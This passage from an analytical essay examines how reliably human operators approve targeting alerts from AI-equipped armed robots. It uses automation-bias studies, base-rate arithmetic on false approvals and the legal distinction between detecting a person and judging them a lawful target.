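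The experiments also provide little evidence on two dangers of a camera on a robot. The aircraft studies could not measure errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before the advice arrived, so they can't show how often an operator would miss a gunman whom the software had missed. The aircraft and Australian studies did make the picture worse, but none of the experiments appears to have tested a narrow field of view, where the picture is sharp but leaves out a bystander.

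### A thousand alerts

Even a careful operator can make many wrong approvals if most alerts are not lawful targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system sends 1,000 alerts and only 20 are lawful targets. If the operator approves all 20 and wrongly approves 2 percent of the other 980, there would be about 20 errors, and about half of the approvals would be wrong. An error rate of 5 percent would produce 49 errors, or about 70 percent of all approvals.

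The result depends heavily on how rare lawful targets are. If 500 of the 1,000 alerts were lawful targets, the same 2 percent error rate would make 10 of the 510 approvals wrong. Lawful targets would be rarer for a robot guarding a fence beside a busy road than for one sent into a tunnel that only fighters use.

More alerts also mean more errors, even if the operator stays just as careful. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that identifies a hundred targets a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. That comparison is about systems that search intelligence records, but a gun that scans around the clock could also produce far more alerts than a sentry would.

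Better detection software would not necessarily reduce the 980, because a correctly detected person may still be a farmer. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the legal question of who qualifies as a target from the stage of classifying and locating someone. Software that recognized rifles would help but would not settle that question. The Australian trainees had been briefed that civilians in the area carried weapons, so they had to judge what the stranger meant to do.
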